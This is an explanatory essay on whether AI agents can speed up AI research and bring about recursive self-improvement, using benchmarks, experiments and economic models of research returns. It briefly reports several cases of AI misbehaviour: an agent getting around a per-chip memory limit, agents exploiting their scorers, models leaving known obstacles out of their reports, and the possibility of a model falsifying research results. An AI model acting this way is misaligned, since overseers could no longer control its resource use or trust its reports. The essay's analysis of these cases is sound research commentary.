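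Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one kind of calculation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplied large tables of numbers during Gemini's own training. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the multiplication, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up roughly a twentieth of the training time. The company also said that days of automated experiments had replaced weeks or more of expert work.

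This is a speed gain, and Gemini contributed to it directly. People chose the kernel and wrote the evaluator, and the signal came from measured running times and a check that the answers were still correct. As with the compiler, Google can reinvest the time it saves, but 1% of a three-month training run is less than a day. Yudkowsky's test is whether a better model noticeably changes when the next one arrives, and by that test this loop is weak. Making it strong would take many such savings in parts of the training that use more time.

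### Tests of training speed

Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

Claude's 52-fold speed-up is much larger than AlphaEvolve's 23% largely because the two started from different code. Test code can contain a lot of waste for a model to remove, whereas Google's engineers had good reason to make Gemini's kernels fast before AlphaEvolve was applied to them. The test result therefore doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs even twice as fast.

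OpenAI tests similar skills. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is the safety report released with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Astra was the first model released outside the company that OpenAI rated "High" for AI self-improvement. Sol did not reach that level.

The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its system for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, is for models that could do AI research entirely on their own. A High rating therefore measures how much a model helps people, and a model could earn it without being able to build a model better than itself.

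The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's descriptions of five tests in his newsletter, thezvi.

| Test | What the model has to do | What a better score shows |
|---|---|---|
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output | Skill at producing speed gains |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy | Skill at producing speed gains, including through better learning methods |
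| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained language model on a stated task, with a fixed budget of time and compute | Skill at making another model more reliable or more able |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a machine-learning competition | Skill at building models that predict well on new examples |
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs | Skill at diagnosis, one part of research judgement |

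In KernelGen, a kernel must give the same output as before, so it can only save time. In the NanoGPT test, a model may also change how the small network learns, as long as the network reaches the required accuracy. This matters for the bootstrap argument because a method for learning more from each page of text could help a large model reach an accuracy it would not otherwise reach.

Second-hand reports of the card say that Astra cut the NanoGPT training time by 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%, or speed-ups of about 1.75 and 1.17 times. Comparing these with Anthropic's much larger speed-up of 52 times doesn't show which company's model is better, because the two companies started from different code. Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump. He thinks the five tests are too few to give a full picture, but good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff see in daily use.

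The same second-hand reports give a score of 81.85% for diagnosing 41 failed experiments, or 33 to 34 of them on average. That is impressive, because the failures came from real research. But the model was told that each experiment had failed, and presumably somebody already knew why, since the answers could not have been marked otherwise. Recognising halfway through a project that it will fail is a harder part of research judgement.

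### Ten agents and one base model

Even with faster code, people still have to choose the data and the training method. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left those choices to AI agents as well. They gave ten leading models, each working as an agent, the same base model from NVIDIA. A base model has been through pretraining only, and this one couldn't end an answer because its stop marker was untrained. The agents had to turn it into a useful assistant through post-training, the fine-tuning and other training that follows pretraining.

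Each agent had six days, $300 to spend on its own thinking, and 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip). The agents had to queue for chips on a shared cluster of 64. The researchers told the agents to train the strongest model they could, and that hidden tests and human judges would evaluate it, but did not say which tests. No person selected the training data or wrote the training code.

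People supplied the base model, the machines and the rules. They also limited how much memory an agent could reserve per chip, after the agents had reserved so much that chips stood idle. One minute later, the agent Grok 4.7 began requesting two chips instead of one, which let it reserve even more memory than before.

All ten agents produced a working assistant. To score them, Huang and colleagues used NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA itself had made from the same base model:

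share of the gap closed = (agent's model − base model) / (NVIDIA Instruct − base model)

The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct over the 12 ability tests on which NVIDIA Instruct led by more than ten points. An agent would close 76% of the gap if the base model scored 20, NVIDIA Instruct 70 and the agent's model 58. Visitors to a research conference and a website also compared answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers turned their votes into chess-style ratings, adjusted for length and formatting because people tend to prefer long answers with lists and bold text.

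| Agent | GPU-hours used | Median share of the gap closed | Adjusted human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| NVIDIA Instruct (reference) | – | 100% | 1,094 |

Astra's assistant was level with NVIDIA's on the adjusted rating, though NVIDIA's led by 21 points before the adjustment. Compute made little difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours because of a score of 59 out of 60 on a test it had written itself, and people still preferred its model to two that had used about 50 times as much compute.

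The formula resembles the PGR from the weak-to-strong experiments, but it measures progress from the base model instead of from the teacher, so an agent's model can get a positive score whether or not it is as good as its builder. The researchers compared the new assistants with the base model, NVIDIA Instruct and each other, but did not include the builders in the ability tests or the human voting. The base model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so the assistant that Astra made from it is very unlikely to be better than Astra.

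The agents' models mostly gained reliability. The base model had acquired its knowledge in pretraining, and the agents taught it to give that knowledge in a usable form. One agent's model scored only 2.3% on a set of science questions because it left out the required final line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers. Only ten of the 120 scores on the 12 tests were higher than NVIDIA Instruct's. The most striking was from the model that Muse Spark 1.3 had trained on long chains of reasoning, which scored 66.7 on competition mathematics, compared with 21.7 for NVIDIA Instruct. But the researchers had run NVIDIA Instruct with its reasoning mode switched off.

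All ten agents fine-tuned on public collections of instructions and answers, and six then trained on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Some also made and checked their own data. GLM-5.3 generated answers to 14,949 mathematics problems and kept the correct ones, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro wrote 5,553 examples of following instructions and tested each with code.

### A second round with human votes

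Huang and colleagues then ran a second stage, in which each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap to NVIDIA Instruct in the adjusted ratings. The median gain was small, at 28 points, roughly the difference between winning 50% and 54% of votes. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved the most, from 207 points behind NVIDIA Instruct to 35 behind. It had been giving very short answers, and its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

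The agents made good use of human votes, which are an outside signal, but the models improved mainly at what the votes measured. Scores on the ability tests rose by a median of only two percentage points of the gap, and the models that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on the tests. One model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of such help rose from 2.6 to 24.5, although the task's instructions had never mentioned safety.

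The second stage only resembled recursive self-improvement. Each agent improved a model that it had made earlier, but the same agent did the work in both rounds. The assistant that GPT-6 Astra trained, for instance, took no part in training the next version. For the loop to be recursive, that assistant would have to train its successor, and it would probably do much worse than GPT-6 Astra.

### Agents at work on smaller models

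Other experiments also use a capable builder to improve a much smaller model. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent tries to improve a small base model's score on one test that the agent knows in advance. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes a system that organises an agent's experiments on this benchmark. The system raised the average score of a base model with 4 billion parameters from 28.06 to 54.49. The official assistant version of that model, which people trained, scored 66.47, so the system closed about 69% of the gap.

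On school mathematics, the small model's score rose from 25.70 to 92.20, close to the official version's 93.18. Such a large gain from post-training suggests that the model had already learned most of the mathematics in pretraining and still had to learn to use it reliably. *RSI-Master* also beat the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex by about 11 points each, so its way of organising experiments, which people designed, seems to matter a great deal.

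According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find the training settings, choose the chips and run the post-training script for Luna, another OpenAI model. OpenAI employee Jason Liu later qualified the claim. Even as first reported, Sol was closer to operating a training process than to inventing one. This is useful work that used to take up researchers' time, but Luna gains no ability that it wouldn't have gained if a person had run the same process.

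### Teaching models to train models

An agent that trains other models might improve if it could learn from its training experiments. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) turns recent research papers and existing evaluations into 281 practice tasks that each require an agent to train a model. It records agents working on these tasks, filters the records for quality, and uses them to train an agent to do this work better.

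*RSI-Prime* (2026) keeps only the runs in which the agent followed the rules and improved the model it was training, then judges each decision within them. The agent sees the full record of each run but learns to imitate only the good decisions, because a successful run can still include bad ones, such as wasting a day on bad data.

This is closer to recursive self-improvement than RSI Arena is, because the model that runs the training experiments is itself trained on their results. The training signal is also sound, since it includes the target model's measured improvement. But imitation can teach only decisions that some agent has already made. If every agent starts with the same mediocre plan and sticks to it, the model has no record of a better plan to learn from.

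*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that agents tend to stick to their plans. Experience from earlier attempts, or more computing power for reasoning, made them better at carrying out their chosen strategy, but neither led them to abandon it, even though they could carry out a different one well. The paper concludes that agents can improve their execution on their own, but not their strategy, and it recommends human guidance at decision points during a run rather than a review before training starts.

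A final score can hide an agent's failure to adapt its method to the task. Suppose two agents both raise a small model's score to 60. One chose a method to suit the task, while the other used the same method it uses for everything, which happened to work. Only the first is likely to do well when the task changes. The paper therefore suggests also measuring how often agents switch strategy, how often they follow suggestions to switch, and how much a better strategy would have improved their results.

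RSI Arena fits this pattern, though it wasn't designed to test it. The ten agents used similar recipes. Astra submitted its final model after 43 of the 144 hours and kept training, but never replaced it. Perhaps Astra had made the best model it could within the budget, but trying something quite different would have been a good use of the remaining four days.

### Objections to the evidence

Nearly all these experiments used small models, and an improvement that works at that scale may disappear at a larger one. For instance, the weak-to-strong training method that Anthropic's agents developed made no clear difference when researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Large training runs also pose problems that small ones don't, such as coordinating thousands of chips for weeks. Human researchers also have to try most of their ideas on small models first, so they face the same uncertainty about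 scale. The best evidence that agents can improve large runs is AlphaEvolve's kernel, which saved time in training Gemini, but the gains shown at that scale so far are modest speedups.

There is also a limit to how much time can be saved on a fixed task. If a training run takes 100 minutes, a 4-fold speed-up saves 75 of them and a 52-fold speed-up saves 98. Going from 4-fold to 52-fold therefore saves only 23 more minutes, and further progress on that task can save at most another two. Defenders of rapid progress can point out that the supply of tasks is not fixed. New chips need new kernels and new kinds of network bring new inefficiencies, so a laboratory will always have something left to speed up, but each new task won't necessarily offer savings as large as the last.

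Cheating is more worrying, because an agent that learns to exploit its scorer can appear to improve without building better models. Some of Anthropic's agents did this in the weak-to-strong study. RSI Arena made cheating harder by keeping the tests secret, and its agents sometimes avoided cheating without being forced to. Astra twice found test questions in its training data, and each time it removed them and restarted from the base model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro deleted more than 200,000 rows of data for the same reason.

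Secret tests help less if the agent also misleads the people who read its reports. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, according to passages thezvi quotes. The card also describes how a model could corrupt later research by altering results or giving researchers a false account of an experiment. A running time is hard to fake if somebody else measures it, but a laboratory can't independently repeat every experiment its agents run.

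A broader criticism is that all these tasks have a clear measure of success. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this point about the usual benchmarks and reports that agents did badly on open research questions. But much of the daily work in a laboratory is also easy to check, and agents are getting better at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight.

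Results vary widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Its researchers still find the agents valuable. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

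## AI agents given open research questions

An agent that speeds up training code can time the code after every change, but a researcher with an open question has no such measurement and must even decide what would count as an answer. This takes research judgement, and the bootstrap argument is most plausible for work that requires it.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers phrased the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They had worked on the same questions for months, so they knew the subject far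 better than most reviewers would.

One question was about the personas that language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for GPU time, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could search the web, run code and delegate work to other agents. It could also have several AI systems review its drafts, one of which saw only the finished paper.

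Both agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems such as four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. The papers' authors thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting. The agents also reported their failures honestly and dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

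The authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1.

### Where the agents' judgement failed

The agent working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours it had some encouraging results from the first method, and it dropped the other two.

The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificially altered data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Small tests often miss real effects. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting that an idea works, it will reject a good idea 70% of the time. The agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so hasty rejections left them with their least interesting ones.

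Both agents had enough resources. They could check their remaining time and money whenever they liked, yet each spent less than half its budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work more slowly.

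The agents also had the criticism they needed. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither agent started again, although each could have handed the question to a new agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. Agents that train other models are similarly reluctant to change strategy.

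### What two rejections establish

The researchers repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether Claude or the software around it was at fault. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It used real-world data better than Claude had, but its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

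Two papers are too few to show much about how often agents would succeed. An agent that could answer half of such questions to a publishable standard would still have a one in four chance of failing both. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

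The study is more informative about how agents fail, because the logs record what the agents did at each stage, and two different models made many of the same mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open questions and how much consists of improving well-defined scores, so it's unclear how much these mistakes hold it back.

### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of research judgement they call experimental taste, which is skill in designing experiments and interpreting the results once somebody has chosen the problem. They wrote eight AI research tasks, which they keep secret so that models cannot learn the answers. In a published but unused sample task, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of messy web pages in nine languages, so that a small model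 trained on the chosen text predicts clean text as accurately as possible.

The model being tested only describes experiments. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so a model can't score better just by being a better programmer. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

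They compared models with this baseline in two ways. The compute multiplier is

computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

The performance multiplier compares only final results, not the time taken, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1. Some hypothetical results show how the two can differ.

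| Researcher | Hours to reach the expert's final score | Own final score | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert | 40 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Earlier model | 20 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Later model | 10 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.2 |

The later model has twice the compute multiplier of the earlier one, but its final result is only 9% better. This happens when improvements get harder to find as a run goes on, because a slightly better score may then take many more hours to reach.

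Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

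Models need much less experimentation to match an expert than they did a year ago, but the quality of their final results is rising far more slowly. Reducing experimentation matters because experiments use scarce computing power. Halving the hours of experiments needed per result helps a laboratory about as much as doubling the speed of its chips. The successors have improved in one part of research judgement, which mainly makes them faster. The benchmark measures this improvement but can't identify its cause. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that it may be a by-product of general progress, since developers may not yet be training models for experimental taste directly.

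### How much a visible score helps

Claude Opus 4.8, the model whose two papers the human reviewers rejected, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best experts. The difference between these results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the model. On TasteVal, a model receives a score after each successful experiment, so a bad idea soon shows up in the score. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to judge for themselves whether a test was good enough to support a conclusion.

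Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of their tasks, which forced the models to devise their own tests. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who could not. But the drops are what one would expect if part of the models' apparent judgement came from seeing the score.

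The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake random variation for an improvement. The rejected papers had a similar weakness. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

None of this required much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system compare 540 of the models' submissions with the existing literature, and it found no entirely new components. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained nothing entirely new either, so TasteVal can't show whether models would fall behind people on a problem that requires invention.

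### Jack Clark's revised forecast

In May 2026, Clark gave a 30% chance that an AI system would train a more powerful successor without human involvement by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In October he wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to be possible in 2027 than in 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that the main reasons for the change were TasteVal and recent mathematical results that looked creative to him. He had previously said that how fast AI could improve itself depended mainly on creativity.

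TasteVal is a good reason to expect models to waste fewer experiments, but a weaker one to expect them to do without people. The models did not have to choose which problem was worth investigating or decide how to change their own systems, as Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) points out. TasteVal also found no inventions, so Clark's case for creativity rests mainly on mathematics, where proof checkers can verify results, and there is no equivalent for checking the choice of a research direction.

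### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or require the system to work alone. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

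By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. But high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. That share doesn't measure how well the agents plan, since researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. The technology writer Ramez Naam sees little change in the same data. He found that agents could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time without help over the seven months as a whole, and that the length was similar in July alone. Naam also estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

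The two readings are compatible. If agents go from completing 20% of four-hour tasks to 40%, they have become much more useful, but the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time may stay the same. Naam's measure is a better guide than OpenAI's to whether agents could work unsupervised, because a long project requires many steps in a row to go right, while OpenAI's better shows how much agents help a researcher who is there to correct them.

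### People in the loop

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, found that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Companies may have systems they haven't disclosed. The study also notes that companies do not systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from ideas that AI systems proposed. Without that information, it is hard to test the weaker form of the bootstrap argument, that a builder's help adds nothing above the builder's own level.

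Some researchers think people should keep taking part in AI research even if AI could do it without them. In a 2025 paper, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argued for "co-improvement", in which developers train models to work with human researchers at every stage, from finding ideas to running experiments. They expect this to be faster and safer than trying to build AI that improves itself without human help.

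The two rejected papers suggest how such a partnership could help. The agents had reasonable ideas and could run the experiments, so a person who told them on the second day to test their best idea properly might have saved the project. But people can help in this way only while their judgement is better than the models'. On TasteVal, the best model already outperformed the best human attempts, at an average cost of $282 per run compared with $9,123. If models also became better than people at choosing problems, safety would be the only remaining argument for co-improvement.

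### Learning judgement from results

Past experiments could provide the outside signal that research judgement seems to lack. A laboratory has records of what its researchers and agents tried and how each attempt turned out. A model could study the situation before each recorded decision, predict the outcome, and learn from the actual result, much as AlphaZero learned from finished games.

Jaffe and Sherburn showed models 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with the earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict each score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score will stay the same and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. That is slow compared with a doubling every three months, but developers could train models directly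 on this task because every prediction can be checked against a measured score.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) applies the same idea to choices. It searches records of agents' work for forks, which are points where the work could have gone in either of two directions. Both branches are run to completion, and the better outcome determines the right answer. A model then sees only what was known at the fork and has to choose. For example, two versions of a program may pass the same tests, but the tidier one makes every later change easier. A model with good judgement would choose the tidier version before any of those changes were made.

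This is a real outside signal, but it depends on the ability of the agents that do the work after the fork. An ambitious idea may lose to a safe one because the agents pursuing it weren't good enough to make it succeed. A model trained on many such results could learn to avoid ambitious ideas, which would reinforce the habit that spoiled the two rejected papers. More capable agents would have to repeat the work to correct the results.

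Where no outcome is available, researchers use human opinion instead. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned models on journals' decisions about which papers to publish. These models were better at rating research proposals in management than eleven leading models, which did barely better than chance. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations. Both methods reward what a field already values, so a model could become very good at predicting success in that field and still overlook an important idea that most experts would dismiss.

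Experts' opinions can also be an unsteady standard. Anthropic built *TASTE*, a test of research judgement, from cases where experienced AI safety researchers had the same preferences. Models did worse on it than people, but the researchers had been able to discuss and revise their choices, and the models could not. One of the test's creators confirmed in reply to a reader that the researchers agreed more often than chance only after those discussions.

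A third possibility is to use AI reviewers as the signal. Kirgis and colleagues note that a system that could reliably judge research might bring rapid progress through reinforcement learning. The reviewer in their own experiment correctly rejected every draft, but this doesn't show that it can tell good research from bad, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same results. Testing that would require including good research among the drafts it reviews.

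Results are therefore the best signal, and they are practical to collect when they arrive quickly. A TasteVal run lasts at most five days, and a large laboratory could do thousands. What models learn from short experiments might also help them choose research problems, where results can take years, but TasteVal did not test this. When Jaffe and Sherburn use their results to adjust forecasts of AI progress, they have to assume that models improve as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments. If models improve more slowly at choosing problems, the adjusted forecasts predict progress that is too fast.

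## When gains compound and when they fade

A better model can do more research, which brings the next model sooner. But developers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more research. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends largely on which effect is stronger.

### A model of the loop

The simplest model describes a laboratory that has a fixed number of chips and leaves all its research to AI. Let S be the efficiency of its software. When S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Let R be the total research effort so far. The returns to research, r, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once, so in suitable units

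S = R^r

More efficient software lets the laboratory run more AI researchers on its chips, so AI adds effort at a rate proportional to S:

effort added per month = c × S

where c is a constant. To double S, the laboratory must multiply R by 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires the same multiplication from a larger starting total, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort. But S is now twice as large, and AI supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

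2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next two depend on r as follows.

| r | New effort compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

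Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. *the ai explosion might never happen* quotes a report that calls the second outcome a "software fizzle". With r = 2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months, which is impossible in a real process. The same report predicts that returns will fall before then.

Research gets harder in every row of the table. Even with r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more new effort than the last, but AI supplies that effort twice as fast. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not enough to show that progress would fade.

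The mathematical model includes only the amount of work AI can do, not its quality. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Doubling S is a gain in speed, and the equations don't predict which new abilities would follow if developers used the savings to train a more capable model.

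The model also leaves out duplicated work. In a fuller version, based on a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. A second number, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research are then r = λ/β, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but duplication makes progress accelerate more gradually, with the first three doublings taking 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months.

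### Estimating r from history

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence about r by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. If efficiency doubles twice a year while effort doubles once, r is 2.

Eth and Davidson collected measurements of how much computing power AI needs to reach a given result. For image recognition, the requirement halved about every 15 or 16 months. For training language models, it halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of that. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for language-model efficiency. They measured effort by the number of researchers in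 the field and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1.

This method may understate r because efficiency figures leave out improvements that let a model do something new. It may also overstate r because it counts only researchers, who also had more and more chips for their experiments. If efficiency quadruples in a year while the number of researchers doubles, r is 2. But if compute for experiments also grows 3.3-fold that year, and researchers and compute are weighted equally in measuring research effort, r falls to about 1.5.

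Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho examined methods for making such estimates in *Estimating idea production* (2024). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that both that study and Eth and Davidson's found that software progress would not accelerate with a fixed number of researchers. This is compatible with the finding about r, because in the feedback loop the workforce grows with S.

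Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole training process. If research effort triples every year, those estimates imply that r is between about 0.4 and 2.1. Progress would fade quickly at the bottom of that range and accelerate rapidly at the top.

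### Work that stays at human speed

If people still have to do part of the research, they limit how much AI can speed up the whole. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the limit:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The work that stays at human speed limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 20 of them need a person. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. If AI does the rest 100 times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, or about 4.8 times faster. However fast AI gets, the project still takes at least 20 days, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 5 times.

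The usual reply is that h can shrink. If a later model takes over half the remaining human work, the limit rises from 5 to 10. A laboratory can also reorganise its work to rely less on people, for example by testing ten ideas instead of waiting for a senior researcher to choose one. But this is practical only if the tests require few resources. The reply also depends on AI continuing to improve at the tasks that are hardest for it, and choosing research problems may be one of them.

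The same limit applies within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. The total compute is the sum of what each algorithm uses, so once the improved algorithm uses almost none, further work on it hardly matters. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. The researchers therefore expect "growth spurts", which stall unless AI also starts to improve the part holding the process back.

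They also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. AI might improve very quickly at optimising algorithms and at other easily checked work, such as mathematics and coding, while progress elsewhere stays slow. The rapid progress could still spread to other areas if a narrow system found, say, a way for models to learn new subjects from far fewer examples.

### Compute for experiments and training

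In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips stays fixed, each researcher gets less compute to test ideas.

How much a fixed supply of chips slows progress depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labour and compute contribute equally to research effort, so effort is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. Doubling AI labour with fixed chips then raises effort by 41% instead of 100%. This halves the strength of the feedback loop, so an r of 1.5 in the basic model would act like 0.75, and progress would fade. If labour and compute are closer substitutes, fixed chips slow progress less. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, extra labour soon becomes useless.

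Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using differences in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as "inconclusive". They suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see how much each team achieved. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

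Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more and more experiments on the same chips. The gain is smaller if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the largest, and the largest keep growing.

Some improvements may also work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

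capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is whichever is smaller. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Improving it to 50 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of the better algorithms.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is otherwise optimistic about rapid progress, but it takes a milder version of this problem seriously. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with training compute held fixed, the estimate of r should be halved. Forethought says this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.

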